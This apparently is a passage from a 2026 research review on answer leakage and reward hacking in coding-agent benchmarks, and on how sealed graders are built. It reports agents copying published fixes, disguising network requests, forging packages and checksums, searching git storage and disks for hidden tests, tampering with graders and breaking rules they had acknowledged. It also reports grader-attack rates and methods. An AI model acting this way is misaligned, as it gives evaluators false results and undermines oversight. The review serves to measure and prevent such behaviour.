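While the agent works, its container can connect only to the language model's address, so the agent can't download the published fix or a newer version of the package. CAIS instead used a list of blocked addresses, which requires someone to think of every site that might hold a copy. The researchers also turned off web tools that run outside the container, since a search tool on another server could still retrieve the fix.

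*Avalon-M1* gives a reason to enforce such limits from outside the container. An agent with administrator rights can replace the programs used to check the container, so those checks may miss the agent's changes. Its developers therefore control the network from outside and keep reference answers on a separate server.

When the agent finishes, or after 49 minutes, the harness saves the agent's changes to the repository as a patch. Replaced programs, running processes and edited package caches stay in the agent's container. An agent could hide an edit by changing the repository's git settings, so *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark with a grader that reads the agent's changes, ignores those settings when recording them.

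The harness then starts a fresh container from the original image and applies the patch. The tests now run with the original Python interpreter and installed packages, so the scripted agent that only replaced Python would fail.

Before adding the hidden tests, the grader restores every file they will overwrite, along with other test data the agent changed. It also removes any of the agent's test files that clash with the hidden ones. These steps undo attempts to weaken the tests. Six reference patches legitimately change fixtures, so the grader has a list of exceptions for them.

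It then clears files that could interfere with an honest run. An interrupted git command can leave a lock file that blocks later commands. Python also stores compiled copies of source files and reuses them if the source file's size and modification time are unchanged. In some runs, an agent's git commands left both values the same, so the grader tested the old code. A fresh container probably prevents most of these problems by itself, but the researchers also grade in the agent's container for comparison.

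Finally, the grader applies the hidden tests, runs them and interprets their output, and the harness reports the grade from the clean container. If that grade differs from the one in the agent's container, the harness grades the patch twice more in clean containers and uses the majority result, so a test with unpredictable results is less likely to decide the score. Before release, the researchers confirmed that each of the 642 tasks passes with its reference patch and fails with an empty patch.

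### What the locked network and clean container caught

During an earlier stage of the repair, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Its success on the other 114 had probably depended on the copied fix, although results also vary by chance between runs.

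Dan and colleagues also cite a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone would not produce so large a difference. The model may have remembered some of the fixes behind the 237 passes that remained, so not all of them are proof of independent work.

Copying rates differed widely. When the researchers left the network open for Claude Opus 5 on the final 642 tasks, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. The restricted network prevented all of this. It also blocked Gemini's attempt to reach a Go package server by disguising the request as traffic to the language model.

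The clean container exposed a less familiar problem, in which some agents built false packages when they could not download the real ones. Projects in the Go programming language record checksums for the packages they use, and Go keeps downloaded packages in a shared cache. Gemini invented checksums or edited the cache in three tasks, while Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling forged a package version. All of these solutions passed in the agent's container but failed in the clean one because the patch did not contain the false package.

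Some of these agents may have wanted a stand-in package so that their code would compile without the network, but a pass with an invented package does not show that the code works with the real one. Dan and colleagues give too few cases to estimate a general rate, but every forgery they describe would have earned full credit under the old grading.

### Submitted code still runs beside the tests

A clean container discards what the agent left outside its patch, but the hidden tests still run the patch's code, which can falsify their results. Dan and colleagues search patches for signs of a forged dependency, such as an instruction to load a package from a directory that the patch adds, or a large new directory that imitates a known library. This search can miss a forgery that lacks these signs.

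Zeng and colleagues measured how much protection a separate container gives. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, they had strong models attack the original graders, the same graders in separate containers, and versions that a weaker model had repaired over up to 15 rounds. The weaker model proposed both attacks and repairs and could read the grader's code. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5.

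| Type of attempt | Original grader | Separate container | Separate container and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with access to the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the grader from the agent more than halved the success rate of attacks made without hints and barely affected honest work. It gave almost no protection against a model that could read the grader's code. That weakness matters for SWE-bench because its grading code is public and a model may have learned it in training. Results were similar on 53 KernelBench tasks, where separation included moving the timer to another process. Opus 5's attack success rate without hints fell from 93.1% to 3.1%, but it was still 92.5% when the model had the grader's code.

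One task, which asked for a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, shows why repairs to the grader took several rounds. The first version of the separate grader copied over the agent's whole working directory, so the agent's own tests could replace the real ones. The repairing model then copied only one source file and added tests from outside. The attacker responded by disabling the function that NumPy, a numerical library, uses to compare results. When the repairing model wrote a new comparison function, the attacker overwrote that one too.

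Later attacks on the same task fabricated answers, skipped tests or ended the run early, and the repairing model changed the grader to check answers independently and require every test to finish. Opus 5 had access to the final grader's code but failed in all three attempts to attack it. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version repaired only once, based on a collection of earlier attacks.

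In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, the grader rebuilds the program from source and runs it under a user account that cannot read the expected outputs or change the score. It stops the program before calculating the score, and gives zero if fewer tests ran than expected. For some tasks based on public test collections, the grader adds modified versions of those tests, with outputs the agent has never seen.

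Running the solution in a separate process from the tests gives stronger protection where the task allows it, but this is hard to do for whole repositories. Even then, *Avalon-M1* points out that a sandbox limits what a submission can do, not what it contains. A patch with a memorized fix will therefore pass however well the container is isolated.

### Costs and mistakes

A strict grader can reject correct work. In one task from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, every correct solution had to update a configuration example that the hidden tests also changed. The old grader kept the agent's version and then could not apply the hidden tests on top of it. Such conflicts caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. Restoring the conflicting files before applying the hidden tests removed the conflicts without changing any of the tests.

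A clean container can also lack something that an honest solution needs. According to Harbor, a separate grader has access only to the files it receives, so it cannot inspect a server that the agent left running. A task that depends on such a server needs either a way to recreate it or a grader in the original container. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a proposed repair passed checks against all 11 stored solutions, but a new honest solution failed because the grader had not received one of its files. An additional check, in which a model solves the task from scratch, caught the error.

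Such checks are important when models repair graders automatically. Without validation of the repairs, Opus 5's honest success rate in the experiment fell to 71.2%, compared with 91.2% with it. The unvalidated graders were also slightly harder to attack, so a developer who looked only at attack rates would have preferred them.

In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 32 tasks download packages while their tests run, so Dan and colleagues reopen the network after the agent has stopped. In principle, a patch could use that connection to fetch the published fix during the test. Developers could keep the network closed by installing the packages in the grading image beforehand, which Harbor supports. Preinstalling them also avoids failures when a package server is unavailable.

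A second container adds work to every attempt, which matters most in training. Lego-X, a project that trains coding models on repository tasks, uses 512 attempts for each update, so grading each attempt in its own container would require another 512 containers. According to its model card, the tests run in a "fresh sandbox". Developers who copy this design need to start the new sandbox after the agent finishes, because one that was fresh at the start of the attempt gives no protection against tampering.

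*Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a training setup that grades repository tasks outside the agent's sandbox by applying the agent's patch in a new one. For terminal tasks, the setup adds the hidden checker only after the agent exits, but runs it in the agent's sandbox. The agent can't read the checker, but it may have replaced a program that the checker uses, as BenchJack did on Terminal-Bench.

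Developers also have to decide what to do with an attempt when the grader crashes. If they discard it as a technical fault, an agent might learn to crash the grader whenever it expects to fail. *Train What You Deploy* checks for faults before the agent starts, when the agent cannot have caused them. Once the agent has started, it is safer to count missing results as failures and review unusual crashes by hand.

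### A specification for a sealed grader

These studies provide evidence for different parts of a sealed grader, but none tested the complete list below. The attack rates come from Claude Opus 5 on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, so they may not apply to repository benchmarks.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Measured support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fix and hidden tests out of the agent's container | Reading the answer from local files | Yes: removing later commits lowered one model's SWE-Bench Pro score by 14 points |
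| Permit only the model's address while the agent works, and enforce this from outside | Downloading the answer | Yes: 114 of 351 successes with copied solutions did not hold up with GitHub blocked |
| Transfer only the patch or the files that the task needs | Carrying over false tests, programs or packages | Yes: attacks with the grader's code succeeded 86.6% of the time when repairs could not change the list of files, and 63.1% when they could |
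| Grade in a fresh container | Using anything the agent altered outside its patch | Yes: attacks without hints fell from 69.9% to 30.1% |
| Restore test files before adding hidden tests | Weakened tests, and conflicts that fail correct work | Yes for conflicts: 44 failed runs fell to none |
| Run submitted code without access to expected outputs or the score | Reading answers or changing the score during the test | Not measured separately |
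| Count missing tests as failures | Passing by ending or skipping the test run | Not measured separately |
| Calculate the score outside the process that runs submitted code, from results it cannot forge | False test reports | Partial: clean evaluation code stopped tampering in a small experiment, but reading a forgeable log from outside did not |
| Try the reference patch, other correct solutions and an empty patch | Rejecting correct work or accepting no work | Yes for correct work: validation kept honest success at 91.2% instead of 71.2% |
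| Attack the finished grader repeatedly with its code available | Weaknesses the designers missed | Yes: attacks with the grader's code fell from 96.1% to 63.1%, so many still worked |

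## What agents do once the leaks are closed, June–December 2026

Sealing a benchmark makes its scores more trustworthy, but a score doesn't show whether the agent still looks for the answer. An agent that searches an empty history and then fixes the bug scores the same as one that fixes it without searching. In the second half of 2026, researchers measured how far scores fall when agents can't reach the answers, and what agents do when there is nothing to find.

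### Cursor's audit and reruns

Cursor, which sells its own coding model, Composer, first had another model audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest effort setting. The auditing model saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed, so the result could not bias its judgement. Jain reports that in 63% of its successful runs, Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

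Agents retrieved most of the fixes from the public web. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected source file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from a later commit in the local history. One agent found a web page that mirrored the benchmark, including the hidden tests and reference patches.

Sometimes an accidental clue started the search. One task from SWE-bench Multilingual concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool. The container included a later copy of jq in which the bug was already fixed, so the agent couldn't reproduce it. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

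Cursor then built a stricter harness. Like the CAIS version, it gives the agent a new repository with a single commit and restores the original history for grading. It also blocks network access except to a list of package registries that the agent may need to install software.

| Model and effort setting | SWE-Bench Pro, standard → strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard → strict |
|---|---|---|
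| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.2% → 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.2% → 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | Not published | 77.8% → 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | Fell by less than 1 point | 76.3% → 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last among 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Opus 4.8 lost 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 to 9 at the two highest.

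Jain concludes that newer models hack far more than older ones. The Opus models fit this, since their losses grew from version 4.6 to 4.7 to 4.8, but the GPT models' losses did not grow. The losses also depend on the prompt, and the model tried to hack more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

Cursor competes with the companies whose models it tested, and it recommends its private benchmark as an alternative. But its own model's score fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes it less likely that the company chose its results to make itself look good.

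The strict scores have errors too. An agent may still be able to install a newer, repaired version of a package from a permitted registry, which would make its score too high. It also loses access to online documentation and the project's earlier commits, which an honest programmer would use, and this would make its score too low.

### Why the score fell by only 14 points

Opus 4.8 often retrieved fixes for bugs it could also have solved itself. That is why its score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, even though 63% of its successes had used a retrieved fix.

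Retrieved fixes account for 63% of 87.1%, or 54.9% of all tasks. The agent solved another 32.2% without retrieval and failed 12.9%. If it had needed every fix it retrieved, its score in the strict harness would have dropped to about 32%. Suppose instead that it again solves everything it had solved without retrieval, and again fails everything it had failed. The rest of the strict score must then come from bugs whose fixes it had retrieved before:

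share of those bugs it can solve = (73.0 − 32.2) / 54.9 = 74%

Neither assumption is exactly true, because two runs of the same model differ by chance. If the model lost a tenth of its earlier honest successes, the share would be 80%. If it solved every task it had previously failed, which is very unlikely, the share would still be 51%. The estimate also assumes that the auditing model's labels are correct and that the strict harness closed the leaks.

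A direct measurement from the SWE-Bench Pro V2 repair gave a similar figure. A model that had copied 351 solutions still solved 237 of those tasks (68%) when GitHub was blocked.

An agent that "can solve" a task may be remembering the fix from training, which no harness prevents. Part of the 14-point loss comes from faulty tasks in the benchmark that leave out details a retrieved patch would supply, so not all of it reflects a lack of ability.

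The 14 points are an estimate of how much the score depended on the shortcut, and the 63% is an estimate of how often the agent took it. An evaluator who looked only at the score would conclude that retrieval was a modest problem, even though the agent usually worked that way.

### Searching where nothing can leak

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers by deleting later commits from the code history and pruning the leftover data, then watched for attempts to find them. The 20 tasks came from a private training collection based on three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Nine models attempted each task three times. They worked in a container with no network and could read the code but not change it, so each run ended in a proposed plan instead of a patch.

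Gui sorted the searches into three levels of severity:

- At the lowest level, the agent tried to read branches newer than the starting commit or to download the fix.
- At the middle level, it went through git's internal storage for commits that no branch or tag leads to.
- At the highest level, it searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the source or for hidden tests, or probed the container's boundaries.

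Listing the full history with an ordinary command did not count, and neither did recalling a fix from memory.

Nearly every model searched on at least some tasks. The models differed widely in the published results for FFmpeg and LLVM. The table leaves out one of those ten tasks, a build failure, because inspecting installed packages was a legitimate part of solving it.

| Model | Tasks with a search in at least one of three runs |
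|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 of 9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 of 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 9 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 of 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 of 9 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash | 3 of 9 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 9 |

Excluding Opus 4.8, which Gui treats as a baseline, 35 of 72 combinations of model and task included a search. A combination counts if at least one of its three runs had a search, so the share of individual runs with a search could be from 16% to 49%.

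The models usually began honestly and started searching for an existing fix when they got stuck. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a fault in how Linux unloads a networking module. It reasoned that benchmarks often clone a repository at the starting commit and that the fix might still be somewhere in the data. It checked the original branch, looked for unreachable commits, tried the network and searched the disk for another copy of the source. When none of this worked, it settled on its own plan.

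Models searched more on harder tasks. Gui measured difficulty by how much the reward varied between attempts, since a task that a model sometimes solves is near the limit of its ability. Seven of the eight models searched on an LLVM task with a reward standard deviation of 1.025, and two searched on another with 0.698. None searched on two of the easiest tasks, correcting an email address in a comment and adding a file type to an image format's description.

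Some of these searches may be innocent. Listing the installed header files counts at the highest level, but a C programmer might do it to check a definition. Gui also doesn't mention any instruction telling the agents not to look for the fix.

Gui's result shows at most that Opus 4.8 did not search in this particular setup. Gui infers that Anthropic has resolved the earlier problem in its recent models, but Jain audited the same model and found it retrieving fixes in most of its successful runs. The setups differed in that Cursor's agent had a working network and could edit files, and probably had a different prompt.

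### Where the searching comes from

Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut the models learned by training in environments that leaked the answer. Developers' own accounts of training make this plausible, because they describe agents that learned to restore a deleted link to GitHub during reinforcement learning. The models' choice of commands also fits this explanation. Few programmers fixing a bug would list the unreachable objects in a git database, but an agent would earn a reward for doing so if the fix were there.

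However, Gui compared finished models without knowing what their developers had trained them on. Ordinary programming knowledge could produce some of the same behaviour. In one FFmpeg run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the project had already fixed the bug and tried to download the current source, which would be the right thing for a programmer to do outside a test.

Unfair tests during training are another possible cause. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* points out that if a test requires something the task never mentions, a model may only be able to earn the reward by getting around the grader. A model that trained on many such tasks could learn to look for the tests, even if most of its environments were sealed.

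*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such tests are in three public collections of training tasks. The study started with 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the buggy code and passed with the reference patch. A language model then examined each task, wrote incorrect patches and ran them through the training grader.

In 1,233 tasks (6.9%), the issue did not mention behaviour that the tests required, so the researchers rewrote the issue. They rejected another 4,028 tasks (22.6%) because the tests were too restrictive or checked the wrong thing. In another 5,351 (30.0%), a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. When Liu and colleagues strengthened weak tests, their model appeared to master fewer of its training tasks but did better on tasks outside the training set.

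These figures show that models could have learned from unfair tests, but not that the models Gui tested were trained on these tasks or learned to search because of them.

*Why do models task game* examines models' motives for gaming tasks instead of the origins of the behavior. It reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's likelihood of gaming a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. A fixed reflex would not respond to such beliefs. The result is still compatible with Gui's explanation, because training can teach a model when a shortcut is worth trying.

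A developer could settle the question by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with leaks and one without, and then counting how often each copy searches for leaks in an environment that has none. The small LeetCode experiment from December 2025 came close to this. Only the copy trained with the loophole learned to replace its tests, so leaky training is enough to create such a habit. Leaky training is probably also the main cause of the searches of git's internal storage, but nobody outside the companies can check.

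### Whether instructions help

The simplest response is to tell the agent not to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* compares four such instructions with the unmodified prompt on 89 terminal tasks. The planted solution and tests are in a directory named `admin`, and a program records every access to them, so detection doesn't depend on a judge. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or changed the planted files.

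| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways to solve the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Do not exploit an information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not open solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the contents of `admin` | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

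The vaguest instruction is the most realistic, because a developer who knew about the leak would close it. It roughly halved how often four of the five models opened the forbidden files. Naming the files in the instruction nearly eliminated access by those four. The fifth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened the files more often with the vague instruction than with none. In one run, its reasoning raised the possibility that running the solution script was an exploit, but concluded that it was a valid way to solve the problem.

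Agents that had not been told to avoid the files broke no clear rule by opening them. A note in the directory explained the files' purpose, but its published text did not forbid reading them. In one such run, Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read a test file containing the full solution, and offered to redo the work without it. The benchmark counts this as a hack, as it does when an agent copies a solution without telling the user.

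The security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 puzzles from the benchmark Cybench, which require an agent to break into a deliberately weak program and obtain a secret string called a flag (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). Many solutions to these puzzles are online, and the agents had web search. Each model attempted every puzzle once with no instruction about cheating, once with a standard instruction to solve it legitimately, and once with a severe instruction that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The researchers searched the transcripts for cheating using a language-model judge, a pattern search and human review.

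| Instruction | Runs with a cheating attempt | Passes that involved cheating | Tasks passed without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

Under the severe instruction, passes that involved cheating fell by 67 and clean passes rose by 42, so total passes fell by only 25. The drop was small because agents had looked up answers to puzzles they could also solve, which is much the same reason Cursor's sealed scores fell so little. Opus 4.8 went from the highest attempt rate of any model (65.2%) to zero, and its clean passes rose from 8 to 14.

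The instructions worked better against web searches than against attempts to find the flag in the agent's own container. Runs with a forbidden web search fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents searched the container rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not searched the container without an instruction did so under the severe instruction. In seven runs with the severe instruction, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

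Results for single models are uncertain. Even when no cheating occurred, 18.9% of puzzles passed under one condition and failed under another, so a difference of four puzzles or fewer may be chance. In a shorter version of *Every Model Cheats* on Dreadnode's website, Kouremetis (2026) writes that anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four models. The full paper attributes such increases to random variation, which is the safer reading.

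In other experiments, instructions helped little or not at all. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on small machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts and hacked in 57.1% of runs. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted exploits they recognized as invalid. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports a hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% after a request to use only methods the designer probably intended.

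The difference may lie in how clearly the instruction identifies the forbidden act. "Do not open the test files" leaves little to interpret, while an agent told to use only valid or intended methods can interpret almost any method as allowed. But developers can write an instruction this specific only for routes they already know about, which they could also close.

### The newest models

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published results that suggest a large improvement. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

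OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, according to the Ukrainian news report InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were at the other end, with rates of 50.9% and 62.8%.

Differences within the leading group may mean little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If a scenario has only one variant, a single cheating run adds 20 percentage points to that scenario's cheating rate and 0.8 points to the average, which equals GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score. The gap between the leaders and the models above 50% is far too large to explain this way.

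Gray Swan's test also covers much more than hidden tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the same test for another model, Beam. It describes tasks that an agent can complete either honestly or by breaking a stated rule, such as by submitting insecure code or leaving the permitted scope of a security exercise. Beam left the permitted scope in none of five runs when it could solve the exercise within that scope, and in four of five when leaving was the only way to succeed.

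An agent that respects stated limits might still search a repository for a fix when nobody has told it not to. Cursor, Gui, Dreadnode and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, so nobody can compare the old and new rates directly. The older results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that their makers' models respond well to explicit rules, which Gray Swan's scenarios contain.

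OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that this earlier model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to get around controls or take destructive actions. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the company would have had to correct serious reward hacking in a short time. It suggests instead that the model recognized the tests and kept this out of its written reasoning.

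More tests of the same kind can't easily refute that objection, since a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass them too. But the objection doesn't explain why Gray Swan's results differ so much between developers, unless the other companies' models fail to recognize tests or don't behave better when they do. Some real improvement seems likely, though records of the models' everyday use would be better evidence of how much.

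### Correcting the score or the behaviour

Jain treats isolation mainly as a way to ensure a benchmark measures what it claims to. By that standard, an agent that searches an empty history has done no harm. Gui is concerned with other settings, such as a programmer's own computer, where the same search of the disk would reach private files, other projects and passwords. Agents under test have also crossed the boundaries meant to isolate them. According to InternetUA, OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

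Isolation during an evaluation cannot change the model, because an evaluation does not update its weights, but it might still discourage an agent within a run. When Superconductor removed later commits from its benchmark, only two agents tried to download more history, which suggests that many agents use an answer they come across but don't search for one that has been removed. Gui's agents were more persistent, perhaps because the tasks were harder. Even in training, attempts can continue when they are never rewarded, as they did with FrogNano.

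Rejecting a cheat also does little to stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated anyway. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% did. Agents were then given a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A sound grader would have protected the score in all these cases, but an agent can still learn how to try a cheat from the transcript of one that was rejected.

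The main reason to count attempts as well as passes is that passes alone don't show how often an agent tries to cheat. Kouremetis describes a model that searches for published solutions on every task but finds only three. A count of successful cheats makes it look almost the same as a model that never searches. In Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, agents tried to cheat 167 times and passed in 78 of those runs, so a review of the passes alone would have missed more than half of the attempts. It would also have exaggerated the effect of the severe instruction, which reduced passes that involved cheating by 86% but attempts by only 74%.

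Attempts are harder to define than passes, and the definition can determine the result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the agent takes as a shortcut to the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that by this measure GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's cybersecurity runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that the same model opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs without an instruction. It also reports results from two older benchmarks, where the model hacked at least 78% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. Comparing attempt rates is therefore useful only when the tasks, prompts and definitions stay the same.

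Some evaluators now distinguish between attempts, exploits and successful exploits. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has a judge model give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.3 counts as an attempt, which can be as little as a search for solution files that has no effect. A score of at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, meaning a strategy for passing the checks instead of making the repair. An exploit is successful only if the run also earns the reward. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they distinguish a brief look in the wrong directory from a deliberate plan.

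It is often impossible to tell afterwards whether an attempt at reward hacking affected the grade. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 transcripts and found reward hacking in 314 of them (69%), but the ordinary records almost never showed whether the attempt had affected the reward. Its remedy is to record what the grader reads and runs, as well as what the agent does.

An agent can also pass a task undeservedly without trying to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls this an unearned pass and gives cases in which an agent received credit for incomplete work because the tests or the task description were faulty. Developers should repair the task in such cases, since penalizing the agent would punish an honest mistake.

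An evaluator can cover all these cases by recording separately whether the agent tried to reach the answer or the grader, whether the attempt affected the result, and whether the work met the requirements. In a well-sealed environment, attempts should never affect the result, whatever the model, so only the number of attempts can show whether a new model has stopped trying.
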